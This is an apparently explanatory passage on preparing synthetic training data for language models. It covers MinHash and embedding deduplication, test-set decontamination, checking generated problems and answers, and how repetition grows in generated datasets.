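Computing the Jaccard similarity of every pair would again take trillions of comparisons, so large pipelines use MinHash to pick out the pairs worth comparing. It works in four steps:

1. A hash function assigns every unit a number that is effectively random, and the program records the smallest number in each problem.
2. The program repeats this with, say, 100 different hash functions, so that each problem has a signature of 100 numbers.
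3. It cuts each signature into 20 bands of 5 numbers.
4. If two problems have all five numbers the same in at least one band, they become a candidate pair.

The more similar two problems are, the more likely they are to record the same smallest number. The original and the copy contain 18 distinct words between them, and each is equally likely to have the smallest number. The two problems record the same number if that word is one of the 14 they share, and different numbers if it is 35, 94, 50 or 140. The chance of a match is therefore 14/18, which is their Jaccard similarity. *Finding Similar Items II* (Schönhuth, 2023) gives this rule for any two sets.

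If two problems have a similarity of s, a band of r numbers matches completely with probability sʳ. With b bands, the chance that at least one matches is

1 − (1 − sʳ)ᵇ.

With 20 bands of 5, a pair with similarity 0.8 has a 0.8⁵ = 0.328 chance of matching in any one band. The chance that it matches in none of the 20 is 0.672²⁰, or about 0.0004, so the method finds 99.96 percent of such pairs. It finds about 47 percent of pairs with similarity 0.5 and about 5 percent of pairs with similarity 0.3. With single words as units, the copy would become a candidate 99.9 percent of the time and the car park problem about 5 percent of the time.

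As similarity rises, pairs go gradually from rarely found to nearly always found. With these settings, a pair exactly at a cut-off of 0.55 has only a 64 percent chance of becoming a candidate. More bands would find more such pairs but also add useless comparisons. Castillo, in *Locality-Sensitive Hashing (LSH)*, describes the opposite change, from 20 bands to 15, which produces fewer false candidates but more misses. By the formula, this lowers the chance of finding a pair with similarity 0.5 from 47 to 38 percent.

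Reflection AI calculates the exact Jaccard similarity of each candidate pair before removing a task, so the randomness in MinHash can lead it to miss a duplicate but not to remove a task whose similarity is below the cut-off. For pretraining text, the company checks candidates by edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. It skips this check for some very repetitive groups and very long documents to save time, accepting that some texts will be wrongly removed.

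### Similar meaning

Embeddings can help find repeated problems that share little wording. A copy of a farm animal problem with only two numbers changed would probably have a cosine similarity close to 1 with the original. The similarity is harder to predict for a car park problem with the same form and numbers as the original, because general-purpose embeddings also reflect the change of subject from animals to vehicles. A similarity cut-off low enough to remove the car park problem might also remove farm problems with quite different mathematics.

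Li and colleagues found that web pages, like problems, can be copies with only the numbers changed. For example, a site may use one template to publish a salary calculator for each US state, changing only the local figures. The pages' n-grams differ enough that MinHash does not detect them as duplicates, and some groups of such pages contain hundreds of thousands of documents. Comparing embeddings after MinHash removed a further 19.4 percent of the collection, reducing it from 7.97 billion documents to 6.42 billion.

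The embeddings also linked many documents that were not duplicates. With GPT-4o as the judge, the share of false matches was:

| Cosine similarity | Pairs that were not duplicates |
|---|---|
| 0.99 to 1.00 | 37.5% |
| 0.95 to 0.96 | 54.5% |
| 0.92 to 0.94 | 71.6% |
| 0.90 to 0.92 | 85.0% |

This is partly because documents in a technical field share many of the same terms, which puts them close together even when they say different things. The same could happen with advanced problems on a narrow topic. However, these rates are for web documents from which MinHash had already removed the easy duplicates, so they may be too pessimistic for a set of short problems.

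Li and colleagues reduced the errors by requiring more than one match. Each match adds points to a document, from 2 for a similarity just above 0.90 to 8 for one above 0.99. The pipeline removes the document only if its total exceeds 10, so a document with just one close copy always stays. In the top similarity band, false matches fell from 37.5 to 28.0 percent. The method works better on templates with many copies than on isolated repeats.

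A cut-off that works for one embedding model may be useless for another. Developers generally train these models to place related texts closer together than unrelated ones, which fixes the order of the similarity scores but not their values. For example, the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0. If a second model adds a third entry of 2 to every embedding, they become (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 2), and their similarity rises to 0.8. The similarity of a closer pair, (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), rises from 0.8 to 0.96. Both models rank the pairs in the same order, but a cut-off of 0.75 marks only the closer pair as duplicates under the first model and both pairs under the second. Li and colleagues found such differences when they tested four real models on the same similarity bands. One of them, jina-v3, gave too much weight to how a text began, and more than 40 percent of its high-scoring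 matches were false.

### Clusters and chains

Comparing all pairs of embeddings is as impractical as comparing all pairs of texts. SemDeDup, a method published in 2023, groups nearby embeddings into clusters and compares pairs only within each cluster. If n items fall into k clusters of equal size, the number of pairs drops from about n²/2 to n²/(2k). For 2.8 million questions in 10,000 clusters, that is about 390 million pairs instead of 3.9 trillion. Clustering also takes computation, because each pass compares every question with every cluster center, which is 28 billion comparisons in this example.

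The method misses duplicates that are in different clusters. If the original lands in a cluster of farm problems and the car park problem in one about traffic, the program never compares them, whatever the cut-off.

Liu and colleagues removed repeats from their design patterns, the flowcharts that describe how an exam question was built. They compared all the patterns within each of 75 disciplines, which meant about 49 million pairs for mathematics. A pattern that occurs in both physics and chemistry therefore stays in both. Within each discipline, they linked any two patterns whose similarity was at least 0.85. They then found the connected components of the resulting graph, which are groups of patterns linked directly or through other patterns. From each group they kept the pattern with the highest total similarity to the others. This left 125,328 of the 132,409 patterns, a reduction of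 5.3 percent.

Connected components can join items that have little in common. Suppose four embeddings are arrows of equal length at 0, 30, 60 and 90 degrees. Neighbors have a similarity of cos 30°, or 0.87, so each links to the next and all four form one group, although the first and last have a similarity of 0. The program keeps one of the two in the middle, say the one at 30 degrees, and discards the one at 90 degrees, whose similarity to it is only 0.5.

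A program could avoid such chains by working through the items in order and discarding each one that is too close to an item it has already kept, as the *Self-Instruct* filter does. In the example, it would keep the arrows at 0 and 60 degrees, and each discarded arrow would be close to one of them. But the result depends on the order of the items. If the program started from 30 degrees, it would keep that arrow and the one at 90. Chains probably did little damage to Liu and colleagues' patterns, since the procedure removed only about one in nineteen. Chains are a greater risk in a larger or more repetitive collection, where more items can link dissimilar ones.

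### Titles and model judges

For *Nemotron 3 Super*, NVIDIA had GPT-OSS 120B write a title of about five to eight words for each problem generated from near-empty prompts, then compared the titles to remove duplicates. This takes one model call per problem, and comparing the short titles takes little compute.

A title omits most of a problem's details, usually including the numbers. The original and the copy could both be titled "Finding rabbits from heads and legs". The car park problem might be titled "Finding cars from vehicles and wheels", and so be kept. If the model described the mathematics instead, it could title all three "Solving a two-type counting problem". The result depends on how abstract the titles are, which the developer can influence through the prompt but not fully control. Problems that need different algorithms could also be merged if they share a vague title such as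 "Finding the shortest path in a graph". NVIDIA found the method effective, but did not publish an error rate.

Reflection AI uses more detailed tags for tasks in which a model operates a computer through typed commands. Each task has up to 460 tags for its subject, its properties and the style of its instructions. The company combines the tags with embeddings to find near-duplicates and tasks built from the same template. Other pipelines compare two problems by the programs that solve them, or by how training on each problem would change a model.

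A developer can also ask a language model whether two problems are the same. Asking about every pair would take far too much computation, so a faster method first selects the pairs to check. *Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to remove factual test questions that asked for a fact also found in the training questions. For each test question, it used embeddings to find the ten most similar training questions and kept those with a similarity above 0.8. Qwen2.5-72B then judged whether each remaining pair asked for the same fact. For TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, this required at most about 113,000 judgments instead of 113 million. The procedure removed 511 of 11,313 test questions from TriviaQA and 310 of 3,610 from Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into a search engine.

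The instructions defined which questions counted as the same. A question about a person's birthplace and another about that person's occupation counted as different, as did two questions about different people that happened to have the same answer. Reasoning problems have no equally clear definition of sameness. A judge could reasonably call the car park problem new because of its setting or a repeat because of its equations, so the prompt has to specify whether the setting or the equations matter. The judge also receives only the pairs that the embeddings select. If the car park problem scores below 0.8 against the original, or ten other problems score higher, the judge never compares the two.

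### Keeping test questions out of the training data

Decontamination uses the same methods to compare training problems with test questions. If a student model has trained on a test question, it may answer correctly from memory, and the score will overstate its ability.

A common method is to search for shared 13-grams, or runs of 13 consecutive words or tokens, because unrelated texts rarely share a run that long. Yuan and colleagues used it to compare *NaturalReasoning* with four sets of test questions, including MATH and GPQA, and removed roughly 700 questions, or 0.026 percent. Liu and colleagues also used 13-grams to check their exam questions, after removing near-duplicates with MinHash.

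An accidental change can easily make the rule miss a copy. Suppose the original chickens-and-rabbits problem is a test question. Its 18 words contain six runs of 13 words, and every run includes both 35 and 94. The copy therefore shares no 13-gram with it, and changing just one of the numbers would have had the same effect. The rule also misses the car park problem. The small number of questions that Yuan and colleagues removed is thus good evidence that few were verbatim copies of test questions, but weak evidence about how many were reworded or renumbered.

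Reflection AI removes a pretraining document if it contains at least 30 percent of a test question's 13-grams (runs of 13 consecutive tokens). Jaccard similarity would be a poor choice here. A 40-token test question has 28 of these runs, while a 10,000-token web page has 9,988. If the page quotes the question in full, it contains all of the question's 13-grams, but their Jaccard similarity is at most about 0.003.

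Decontamination can justify a lower cut-off than ordinary deduplication, because a leaked test question makes the evaluation less reliable, while wrongly discarding a training problem loses only one example. Reflection AI therefore lowers its cut-off for seven-character runs from 0.95 to 0.80 when one of the two items belongs to a test. The copy scores 0.69, so the lower cut-off would still miss it. In *Nemotron 3 Super*, NVIDIA first removed exact matches with four programming tests, then anything whose embedding had a similarity above 0.8 to a test item. The embedding check would probably catch the copy and might catch the car park problem.

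For competitive programming, Reflection AI uses word comparisons and embeddings to flag possible matches between training and test problems. A language model then helps judge whether the solution to the training problem would solve the test problem after only mechanical changes. The car park problem would count as contamination by that standard, because a program that solves the original would need only new variable names.

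## How generated problems and answers are checked

Pipelines have to check whether a generated problem is well posed, whether its stored answer is right, and whether its difficulty suits the student. The chickens-and-rabbits puzzle with 93 legs has no solution. With 94 legs it has one, but a teacher may store 13 as the answer instead of 12. Even a sound problem with the right answer teaches nothing if the student always solves it. Most tools check only one of these properties.

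### Whether the problem is well posed

A well-posed problem is clear, consistent and complete enough to have a definite answer. The test that takes the least compute is a solvability prompt, which asks a model whether a problem is well-posed. The model may give its opinion without working through the problem. *FLAMES* (Seegmiller, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), a controlled comparison of ways to produce synthetic mathematics problems, tried such a prompt on 500 human-written problems from the MATH test. Nearly all of them should be solvable, but the model rejected 30 percent.

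| Difficulty level in MATH | Problems | Share accepted as solvable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 43 | 86.0% |
| 2 | 90 | 83.3% |
| 3 | 105 | 77.1% |
| 4 | 128 | 68.8% |
| 5 (hardest) | 134 | 50.7% |

The prompt partly measured difficulty. In the main experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model acted as judge and kept 70,000 of 150,000 synthetic problems. If it wrongly rejected 30 percent of the valid problems here too, and accepted no invalid ones, then about 100,000 were valid and it rejected about 30,000 of them. It probably accepted some invalid problems, which would lower both figures. A stronger judge would presumably make fewer mistakes.

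Even strong models can miss real faults in a problem. To build a set of unsolvable problems, *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (2025) inserts contradictions into solvable ones and has DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, look for them. If the model finds nothing, the pipeline gives it the plan for the contradiction and prompts it again. This second check is hardly independent, because the model has just been told what is wrong. The researchers also checked their final test set by hand.

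Developers can make a judge more useful by telling it what to look for. The prompt in *Code2Math* (2026) tells a model to work through the derivation rather than trust the text, and lists typical faults, such as a proof that covers x > 0 and x < 0 but omits x = 0, or a theorem applied without checking its conditions. *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) asks for separate verdicts on the problem, the solution and the completeness of the final answer. If a puzzle asks for the numbers of chickens and rabbits, a correct solution that ends with "12" fails only on completeness. The prompt also tells the judge to reject any problem whose intended answer is "no solution", so the judge would discard the 93-leg puzzle even if it was intended as a trick question.

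A pipeline can check a problem better if it starts from the answer. *ReverseMath* (2026) takes a solved problem, hides one of its numbers and asks for that number. Maya's problem might become "Maya buys some notebooks at 4 dollars each, pays with a 20-dollar note and gets 8 dollars change. How many notebooks does she buy?" The answer has to be 3. A model then either solves the new problem or reports that it has no unique answer or that the text reveals the hidden number. For example, if the original problem squares the hidden number, both 3 and −3 can be answers. If the model returns a solution, a program accepts the problem only if the solution equals the hidden number. This check can still accept a badly worded problem if the model guesses what the writer meant, and it rejects good problems that are too hard for the model.

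In *HERMES*, Li, Goswami and colleagues (2026) trained a model to divide work among fresh copies of itself, and needed problems with several parts. A program joined existing problems and computed the new answer from the known ones. For instance, joining Maya's problem (answer 8) to the tank problem (answer 5) gives a problem that asks for the remainder when the sum of the two answers is divided by 1,000, which is 13. Claude Sonnet 5 then rewrote each problem to read more naturally. To catch accidental changes in meaning, the same model tried each problem five times before the rewrite and five times after. The pipeline rejected the rewrite if all five later attempts were wrong, or if the success rate had fallen to a third of its earlier level or less.

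Of 1,141 problems, 708 (62 percent) passed. A pass is good evidence that the rewrite kept the answer, because a random guess at a remainder from 0 to 999 has only a one in a thousand chance of being right. A failure is weaker evidence of a fault. If the model solves an unaltered problem one time in five, it will fail all five later attempts with probability 0.8⁵, or 33 percent. Joining problems also makes them harder, because a model that solves each of three parts 80 percent of the time gets all three right only 51 percent of the time. The 433 rejected problems therefore probably include some that were hard but not faulty.

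When a question is about a document, a reviewer can check the answer against the text. Bashir, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data*, generated questions from German statutes. A reviewing model, which saw only the statute, checked that each question was answerable, that the text fully supported the answer, and that the pair did not repeat another. It kept 23,905 of 31,777 pairs (75 percent). Most of the rejected pairs had easier questions, which were paraphrased the most, and the model kept all 441 questions that combined several provisions. Bashir and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the filter removes noise and keeps rare material. The same result could also mean that the model was poor at finding mistakes in the hardest questions.

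### Whether the answer is right

When the correct answer isn't known in advance, pipelines often rely on agreement between several attempts. In *FLAMES*, a 7-billion-parameter teacher model attempted each of 150,000 problems three times. All three answers matched for 45,000 problems, and at least two matched for 90,000. For the other 60,000, or 40 percent, no two answers matched. Presumably some of these problems were too hard for the teacher and others had no definite answer, but comparing the answers doesn't show which are which.

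Agreement also fails when the attempts share a mistake. Take the question "Five posts stand in a line, 10 metres apart. How far is it from the first to the last?" The answer is 40 metres, because there are four gaps, but 50 is an easy mistake. If a teacher answers 50 on 60 percent of its attempts and 40 on the rest, a majority vote over three attempts will choose 50 about 65 percent of the time, and a vote over 101 attempts will choose it about 98 percent of the time. Taking more attempts makes the vote more reliable only if the right answer is the most common one.

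Using different models reduces this risk, since they are less likely to make the same mistake. *Automatically Generating Hard Math Problems from Hypothesis-Driven Error Analysis* (2026) targets topics on which models do badly, where the generator's own answers are least reliable. The researchers compared answers from DeepSeek-R1, o3 and GPT-5, then checked them by hand. The manual check still matters because models trained on much the same text can make the same mistakes.

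Agreement is weaker evidence for multiple-choice questions because there are few possible answers. With four options, at least two of three random guesses match 62.5 percent of the time. For the multiple-choice data in *Nemotron 3 Super*, Qwen3-235B wrote the questions and DeepSeek-V3 answered each one several times. NVIDIA kept the solutions that agreed with the most common answer, which gave about 3.5 million examples. It does not report how many it discarded or how large a majority it required. Using a second model helps keep Qwen3-235B's misreadings of a question out of the answer, but all the votes came from DeepSeek-V3, so they could share its errors.

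A reward model is trained to score responses, usually on examples of which responses people or other models preferred. One of the six filters that Seegmiller and colleagues compared used a reward model to choose the best of the three solutions. This helps only when at least one solution is right. If a teacher solves a problem 40 percent of the time, all three attempts fail with probability 0.6³, or about 22 percent, and then even a perfect ranking selects a wrong answer. The reward model may also give higher scores for a tidy layout or a confident tone.

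A language-model judge reads a solution and gives a verdict with reasons. It can assess proofs and explanations, which can't be checked by comparing final answers alone. However, the same model often writes the solution and judges it. In *Nemotron 3 Super*, GPT-OSS 120B wrote some programming solutions and then graded and corrected them, and one Qwen3 model both wrote and evaluated the formal logic problems. A model that misapplies a rule of logic in a solution will probably make the same mistake when grading it. Judges may also favor text in the style of their own model family, as they may have done when ranking the CHIMERA problems. A judge from another family avoids that bias but may still make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the solution.

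### How agreement selects easy problems

Suppose a pipeline has 1,000 well-posed problems, 600 easy and 400 hard, and the teacher solves each easy problem with probability 0.9 and each hard one with probability 0.4. If a filter requires three correct answers, an easy problem passes with probability 0.9³, or 0.729, and a hard one with probability 0.4³, or 0.064. About 437 easy problems and 26 hard ones remain, so the share of hard problems falls from 40 percent to under 6 percent.

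| Requirement | Easy problems left | Hard problems left | Hard share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 400 | 40% |
| At least two of three answers correct | 583 | 141 | 19% |
| All three correct | 437 | 26 | 5.5% |
| All five correct | 354 | 4 | 1.1% |

The filter removes valid problems solely because they are difficult for the teacher model, and a stricter filter removes more of them.

The hard problems that pass the filter are also the most likely to have wrong answers, because a real filter can check only whether answers agree. Suppose the teacher gives the same tempting wrong answer to each hard problem 30 percent of the time. Three attempts will agree on it with probability 0.3³, or 0.027, which adds about 11 hard problems with wrong answers to the 26 with right ones. Nearly a third of the remaining hard problems would have wrong answers, even though all of them passed the strictest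 three-answer test. Seegmiller and colleagues warn that filters can remove legitimate problems, especially harder ones, and their student models did better on the full set of 150,000 than on the smaller filtered sets.

### Running code and checking proofs

A pipeline can check solutions to programming problems by running them against unit tests, which are short checks that a program returns the expected output for a given input. If the tests are correct, a passing solution gives the right output for those inputs. But a model that writes both the solution and the tests can make the same mistake in each. For example, a model asked for the median of a list may write code that sorts the list and returns the middle element. For 1, 2, 3 and 10, this code returns 3, although the median is 2.5. If the model's test also expects 3, the wrong solution passes.

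*InfoSynth* (Garg, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how many problems pass such a check. Its pipeline produces Python problems for testing models, but the method would work equally well for training data. GPT-4o changes or combines existing problems, then writes a solution and tests for each new one. A program runs the solution and tests and returns the results to GPT-4o, which revises its work for up to three or five rounds and can see all its earlier attempts. The first three rounds bring most of the benefit. The starting problems were short Python exercises from MBPP and harder problems from the website LeetCode. In a second version of each run, the pipeline favored new problems that were unlike existing ones.

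| Starting problems and changes | Kept in the plain version | Kept when favoring unlike problems |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP, made easier, similar or harder | 539 of 1,002 (54%) | 570 of 992 (57%) |
| MBPP, made only harder | 219 of 1,007 (22%) | 468 of 994 (47%) |
| LeetCode, made easier, similar or harder | 163 of 997 (16%) | 177 of 991 (18%) |

The yield generally falls as problems get harder. It is lowest for LeetCode, and among the plain MBPP runs it drops by more than half when GPT-4o is used only to make problems harder. Favoring dissimilar problems produced easier ones, and more of them passed the filter. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the filter biases the set towards problems with short chains of reasoning.

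In a manual check of 100 problems from each set, 96 to 98 percent were fully correct. This is strong evidence about the problems that passed the filter, but it doesn't show how many good ones were rejected. Some rejected problems had correct solutions but wrong tests. For example, GPT-4o could write code for Delannoy numbers, which count certain paths across a grid, but had trouble giving the exact values that the tests needed. Because GPT-4o could revise the tests as well as the solution, it could also have made faulty code pass by changing a correct test to match it. The manual check suggests that this rarely happened.

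Tests can also check for behavior that the problem description leaves out, such as returning −1 for an empty list. In a final step, GPT-4o added such details to the descriptions. Most models' scores then rose by roughly 5 to 15 points, so a good part of their earlier failures came from incomplete descriptions.

*CreativeBench* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) built part of its test collection by starting with the solution and writing the problem description last. GPT-4.1 combined existing programs into a new one, ran it, and then wrote test inputs. The program's own outputs became the expected answers. The solution therefore passes its tests automatically, and the main danger is that the description asks for something else. GPT-4o audited the full collection for such faults. Three human experts then reviewed 300 of the audited problems and found 89.1 percent valid.

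Formal proof checking gives the strongest guarantee for mathematics. A proof assistant such as Lean checks every step of a proof against the rules of logic, so an accepted proof establishes the formal statement. The weak point is the translation from ordinary language into that statement. For the 93-leg puzzle, the statement would be that if c and r are whole numbers with c + r = 35 and 2c + 4r = 93, then r = 12. No whole numbers meet these conditions, and anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean would accept a proof of this statement, or of the same statement with r = 13. A pipeline can guard against contradictory conditions by also requiring a proof that some values of c and r satisfy them, but neither proof would show that the formal statement matches the question in words.

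### Tasks for agents

Some training tasks require a model to act as an agent and use tools, such as changing a calendar in response to an office request. NVIDIA's *Generating Training Data* describes how to generate such requests for an environment with 27 tools and six databases. The pipeline simulates an agent's attempts at each request, but only to filter out poor tasks. The runs used for training come from the real environment. For the request "Move my Thursday meeting with Priya to Friday," a simulation may show that the request makes sense, but only the real database can show whether the meeting exists. After a real run, a program can compare the calendar with the expected result, which is more reliable than asking a judge whether the agent's report sounds right. However, the comparison can reject a valid choice if Priya is free at several times on Friday. If it checks only the calendar,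 it can also miss damage elsewhere, such as a deleted contact.

### Whether the difficulty is useful

RLVR needs a mix of right and wrong attempts, so developers use a pass-rate window, which keeps only problems that a model solves on some attempts and misses on others. Li, Goswami and colleagues applied one during training, using only groups of attempts that contained both right and wrong answers. This updates the selection as the student improves, whereas a selection made before training becomes outdated. The *CreativeBench* researchers used pass rates to keep their test hard, dropping every problem that GPT-4 solved on all five attempts.

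A few attempts give only a rough estimate of difficulty. A problem that a model solves 90 percent of the time has a 59 percent chance of five successes in a row, so the *CreativeBench* rule would keep about four in ten such problems. A problem that a student solves 10 percent of the time has a 43 percent chance of eight straight failures, and a developer who then drops it as impossible loses a problem the student could have learned from. More attempts would make the estimate more accurate but take more compute.

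A pass-rate window also conflicts with an agreement filter. If one model supplies both the answers and the pass rate, the agreement filter favors problems that the model nearly always solves, and the window removes many of them. Pipelines can avoid much of this conflict by taking answers from a strong teacher and pass rates from the weaker student.

The most damaging failure is a faulty problem that can still have an ideal pass rate. "How many days is it from Monday to Friday?" has the answer 4 or 5, depending on whether Monday counts. If the stored answer is 4 and the student gives it half the time, the pass rate is 50 percent, where the training signal is strongest, and RLVR trains the student to prefer an arbitrary reading. The question about the five posts does more harm if a majority vote has stored 50 as its answer. If the student makes the tempting mistake on only some attempts, its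 pass rate falls inside the window, and training rewards the mistake.

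## How repetitive generated problem sets are

Checking problems one at a time cannot reveal whether a set repeats itself. Several research groups have measured repetition in generated text before training a student model on it. Their results vary widely, partly because they define repeats differently and partly because larger sets contain more repeats.

### Repeats in small sets

In *Agents-as-Peers*, Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026) had 12 models from nine companies write 35 questions each. The models worked independently from the same prompt, which listed five categories, including logic, factual knowledge and current events. The researchers kept all the repeats, and a human audit then found 346 distinct tasks among the 420 questions. About 18 percent of the questions were repeats, mostly in logic and factual knowledge. Six were versions of a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a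 ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the solver has to find the price of the ball (5 cents). Using several generators protects against repetition less than one might expect, since models trained on much the same text can tend to produce the same problems.

The share of repeats also depends on how many problems are generated. Suppose a generator picks at random from K equally likely problems. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) show in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* that the chance that a given problem has a copy among N others is about 1 − e^(−N/K). If K is 50,000, about 2 percent of problems have a copy in a set of 1,000, 18 percent in a set of 10,000, and 86 percent in a set of 100,000. A developer could therefore see almost no repetition in a trial batch of 1,000 problems and still end up with a large dataset in which most problems have copies.

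### Generating without a memory

Lingo and Chhajer (2026), in *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, asked GPT-5-mini for five items in each of 200 new conversations. They counted an item in the last 250 as a repeat if its cosine similarity to any of the first 250 was above 0.85. The last column below shows how many equally likely items would produce the same share of repeats, calculated with the formula above.

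| Type of item | Repeats | Equivalent number of items |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions in biology and computer science | 34% | about 600 |
| Creative writing prompts | 8.4% | about 2,800 |
| Ideas for sustainable packaging | 4.0% | about 6,100 |

Real generators don't choose evenly, so common questions repeat more often than this and rare new ones keep appearing. The figures also depend on the embedding model. When Lingo and Chhajer measured the packaging ideas with a different model, the share of repeats fell from 4.0 to 0.8 percent.

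Later batches contain more repeats only because there are more earlier items to repeat. The paper calls this increase cross-batch mode collapse and describes it as a progressive loss of diversity, but every request was the same, so the 200th batch came from the same distribution as the first.

Their remedy, Dynamic Context Evolution, has three parts:

1. The generator estimates how likely another model would be to suggest each idea, and a program discards ideas rated at 10 percent or more.
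2. The program stores an embedding of every accepted idea and rejects new ones with a similarity above 0.85 to any of them.
3. The program rewrites the prompt for each batch. It lists the ten latest ideas, five from crowded areas, and the categories that have few ideas so far. It also adds one of four rotating instructions, such as imagining how a marine biologist would approach the task.

With all three parts in place, the share of repeats was zero for every type of item, largely because the filter and the measurement use the same cut-off. The share of ideas that the memory rejected is better evidence. For exam questions, adding the changing prompt to the other two parts lowered rejections from 15.5 to 8.1 percent. For packaging ideas from Claude Haiku 4.5, a more repetitive generator, rejections fell from 30.1 to 11.0 percent, but for GPT-5-mini they hardly changed (5.7 to 5.0 percent).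 These are single runs, but they suggest that a generator repeats itself less when its prompt includes what it has already written.

The obviousness rating looks less useful. Lingo and Chhajer applied it to 1,000 packaging ideas that GPT-5-mini had written without any of the three parts. It would have rejected 852 of them, though 826 of those were not close to any earlier idea. The ratings also barely correlated with how typical an idea was. A developer who used this rule on mathematics problems would probably discard many distinct, ordinary ones.

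### Generated and human-written mathematics

Even after an embedding filter removes close copies, most of the remaining problems may require the same kind of work. Tan and colleagues tested for this with 1,477 human-written practice problems from an American school curriculum, covering 20 units from grade 6 to second-year algebra. They gave six models a description of each unit and asked for practice problems. They also tried two prompts meant to increase diversity. In one, they asked for 20 problems at once, with an estimated probability for each. In the other, they asked for 20 problems that differ in what they teach.

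The table gives the average similarity between problems from the same unit for the two strongest models. Phrase overlap measures shared sequences of up to three words. In the masked columns, placeholders replace names and numbers.

| Source of problems | Phrase overlap | Phrase overlap, masked | Embedding similarity, masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.2, plain prompt | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
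| GPT-5.2, 20 with probabilities | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2, 20 that differ | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, plain prompt | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, 20 with probabilities | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, 20 that differ | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.46 |

The diversity prompts made the problems much more varied. With names and numbers masked, Gemini's problems were about as varied as the human-written ones. Some of the improvement came only from different names and numbers, since masking them removed 25 to 51 percent of the drop in phrase overlap for these two models.

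The kinds of task changed much less. Problems in which the pupil computes a value made up about 49 percent of the human-written set, 81 percent of the models' problems under the plain prompt, and 64 percent under the diversity prompts. Problems about finding the mistake in someone's reasoning, or connecting an equation to its graph, each made up less than 1 percent of the models' output, and the diversity prompts barely changed that. Fine-tuning two small generators on human-written problems from half of the units did not help much either. Of the problems they generated, 96 percent still involved computing a value or constructing something, such as a graph.

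A language model assigned these labels, which matched human labels in 88 percent of a sample, so labeling errors are unlikely to explain the gap between 49 and 81 percent. But the comparison favors the human writers, because curriculum authors presumably plan a unit's problems together, while a model under the plain prompt writes each problem without seeing the others. The diversity prompts partly remove this disadvantage by asking for 20 problems at once.

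The missing kinds of task may also matter less in reasoning data than they would in a classroom. Developers who need to check answers automatically would favor computation problems even if people wrote every problem. But the student model then gets little practice at finding mistakes.

Generated questions can be much less repetitive when they draw on varied source texts. In *WildSci* (2026), a dataset of science questions generated from research papers, pairs with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 made up only 2.7 percent of one subset and 2.3 percent of another. Some of these pairs tested different things. In a pair with a similarity of 0.902, one question required a numerical estimate and the other a comparison of selectivity. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Lingo and Chhajer, who used a looser cut-off and a different embedding model.

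### Crowding in large collections

Kazdan and colleagues studied how repetition grows at a much larger scale. They embedded about 190 million educational web documents from an already deduplicated collection, drew samples of 10,000 to 100 million documents, and found each document's most similar neighbor in its sample.

As a sample of documents grows, nearest neighbors get closer even when nothing repeats. If N documents were spread evenly through a space of d dimensions, the gap between neighbors (1 minus their cosine similarity) would shrink in proportion to N^(−2/d). With 20 dimensions, a tenfold increase in documents would shrink the gap by about 21 percent. The gap between the web documents followed a power law of this kind up to roughly a million documents. Beyond 10 million, it shrank much faster, which suggests that many of the added documents repeated the meaning of others.

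When the researchers repeated the test on Recycling-the-Web, a synthetic collection of 44 million documents, the results departed from the power law at about a tenth of the size. This is fairly direct evidence that the synthetic text covers a narrower range of meanings. However, it comes from a single synthetic collection of general text, and any difference in how thoroughly the two collections were deduplicated could account for part of the result. A set of only mathematics problems would probably become crowded at a smaller size, because its subject is narrower.

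### How much a repeated example is worth

The effect of a repeat also depends on the model that trains on it. Training on a text changes a model's parameters, and the gradient describes the direction and size of those changes. Kazdan and colleagues altered 1,000 web texts, for example by deleting about one word in twenty, capitalizing every other letter, or translating them into Chinese, French or German. They compared the gradient for each original text with the gradients for its altered versions and for unrelated English texts.

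In weaker models, gradients mostly reflected surface features such as language and capitalization. The gradient for a translation was often no closer to the original's than the gradient for an unrelated English text. In more capable models, texts with the same meaning consistently produced more similar gradients. The same change occurred within a single model during training, and it occurred earlier in larger models. Reworded problems may therefore help a stronger student model less than a weaker one.

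Kazdan and colleagues use this to estimate how many independent examples a repetitive dataset is worth. Let n be the number of examples, K the number of equally common meanings, and ρ the similarity of the updates from two different texts with the same meaning, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The effective sample size is

n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)/K).

In a set of n examples with K meanings, each example shares its meaning with about (n − 1)/K others and overlaps with each of them by ρ. With a million examples and 50,000 meanings, that is about 20 others. If ρ is 0.1, we divide the million by 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 3, so the set is equivalent to about 333,000 independent examples. If ρ is 0.5, we divide by 11, and the set is equivalent to about 91,000.

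Adding more examples of the same meanings soon stops helping. Two million examples would be worth 400,000 at ρ = 0.1 and about 95,000 at ρ = 0.5. No number of examples could be worth more than K/ρ, which is 500,000 at ρ = 0.1 and 100,000 at ρ = 0.5.

When some meanings are more common than others, K becomes 1/Σw², where w is each meaning's share of the examples. If one meaning made up just 1 percent of the million examples and the others shared the rest equally, K would fall from 50,000 to about 8,400. At ρ = 0.1, the effective sample size would drop from 333,000 to about 77,000, and deleting that meaning's 10,000 examples would bring it back to 332,000. The formula measures how strongly common meanings influence the average update, so it can give a low figure for a dataset that still has all its rare examples.

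Kazdan and colleagues used exact copies in their training runs because they could not afford to train models with billions of parameters, which would be more likely to treat paraphrases as repeats. Each model had between 34 and 344 million parameters and drew documents at random from a pool of 100,000 to 100 million, so a smaller pool meant more copies. The smallest model did about as well with a small pool as with a large one, but the penalty for a small pool grew quickly with model size, partly because the larger models trained on more documents and so repeated each one more often. Even so, a developer who tests a repetitive dataset on a small model could miss the harm it would do in a full training run.

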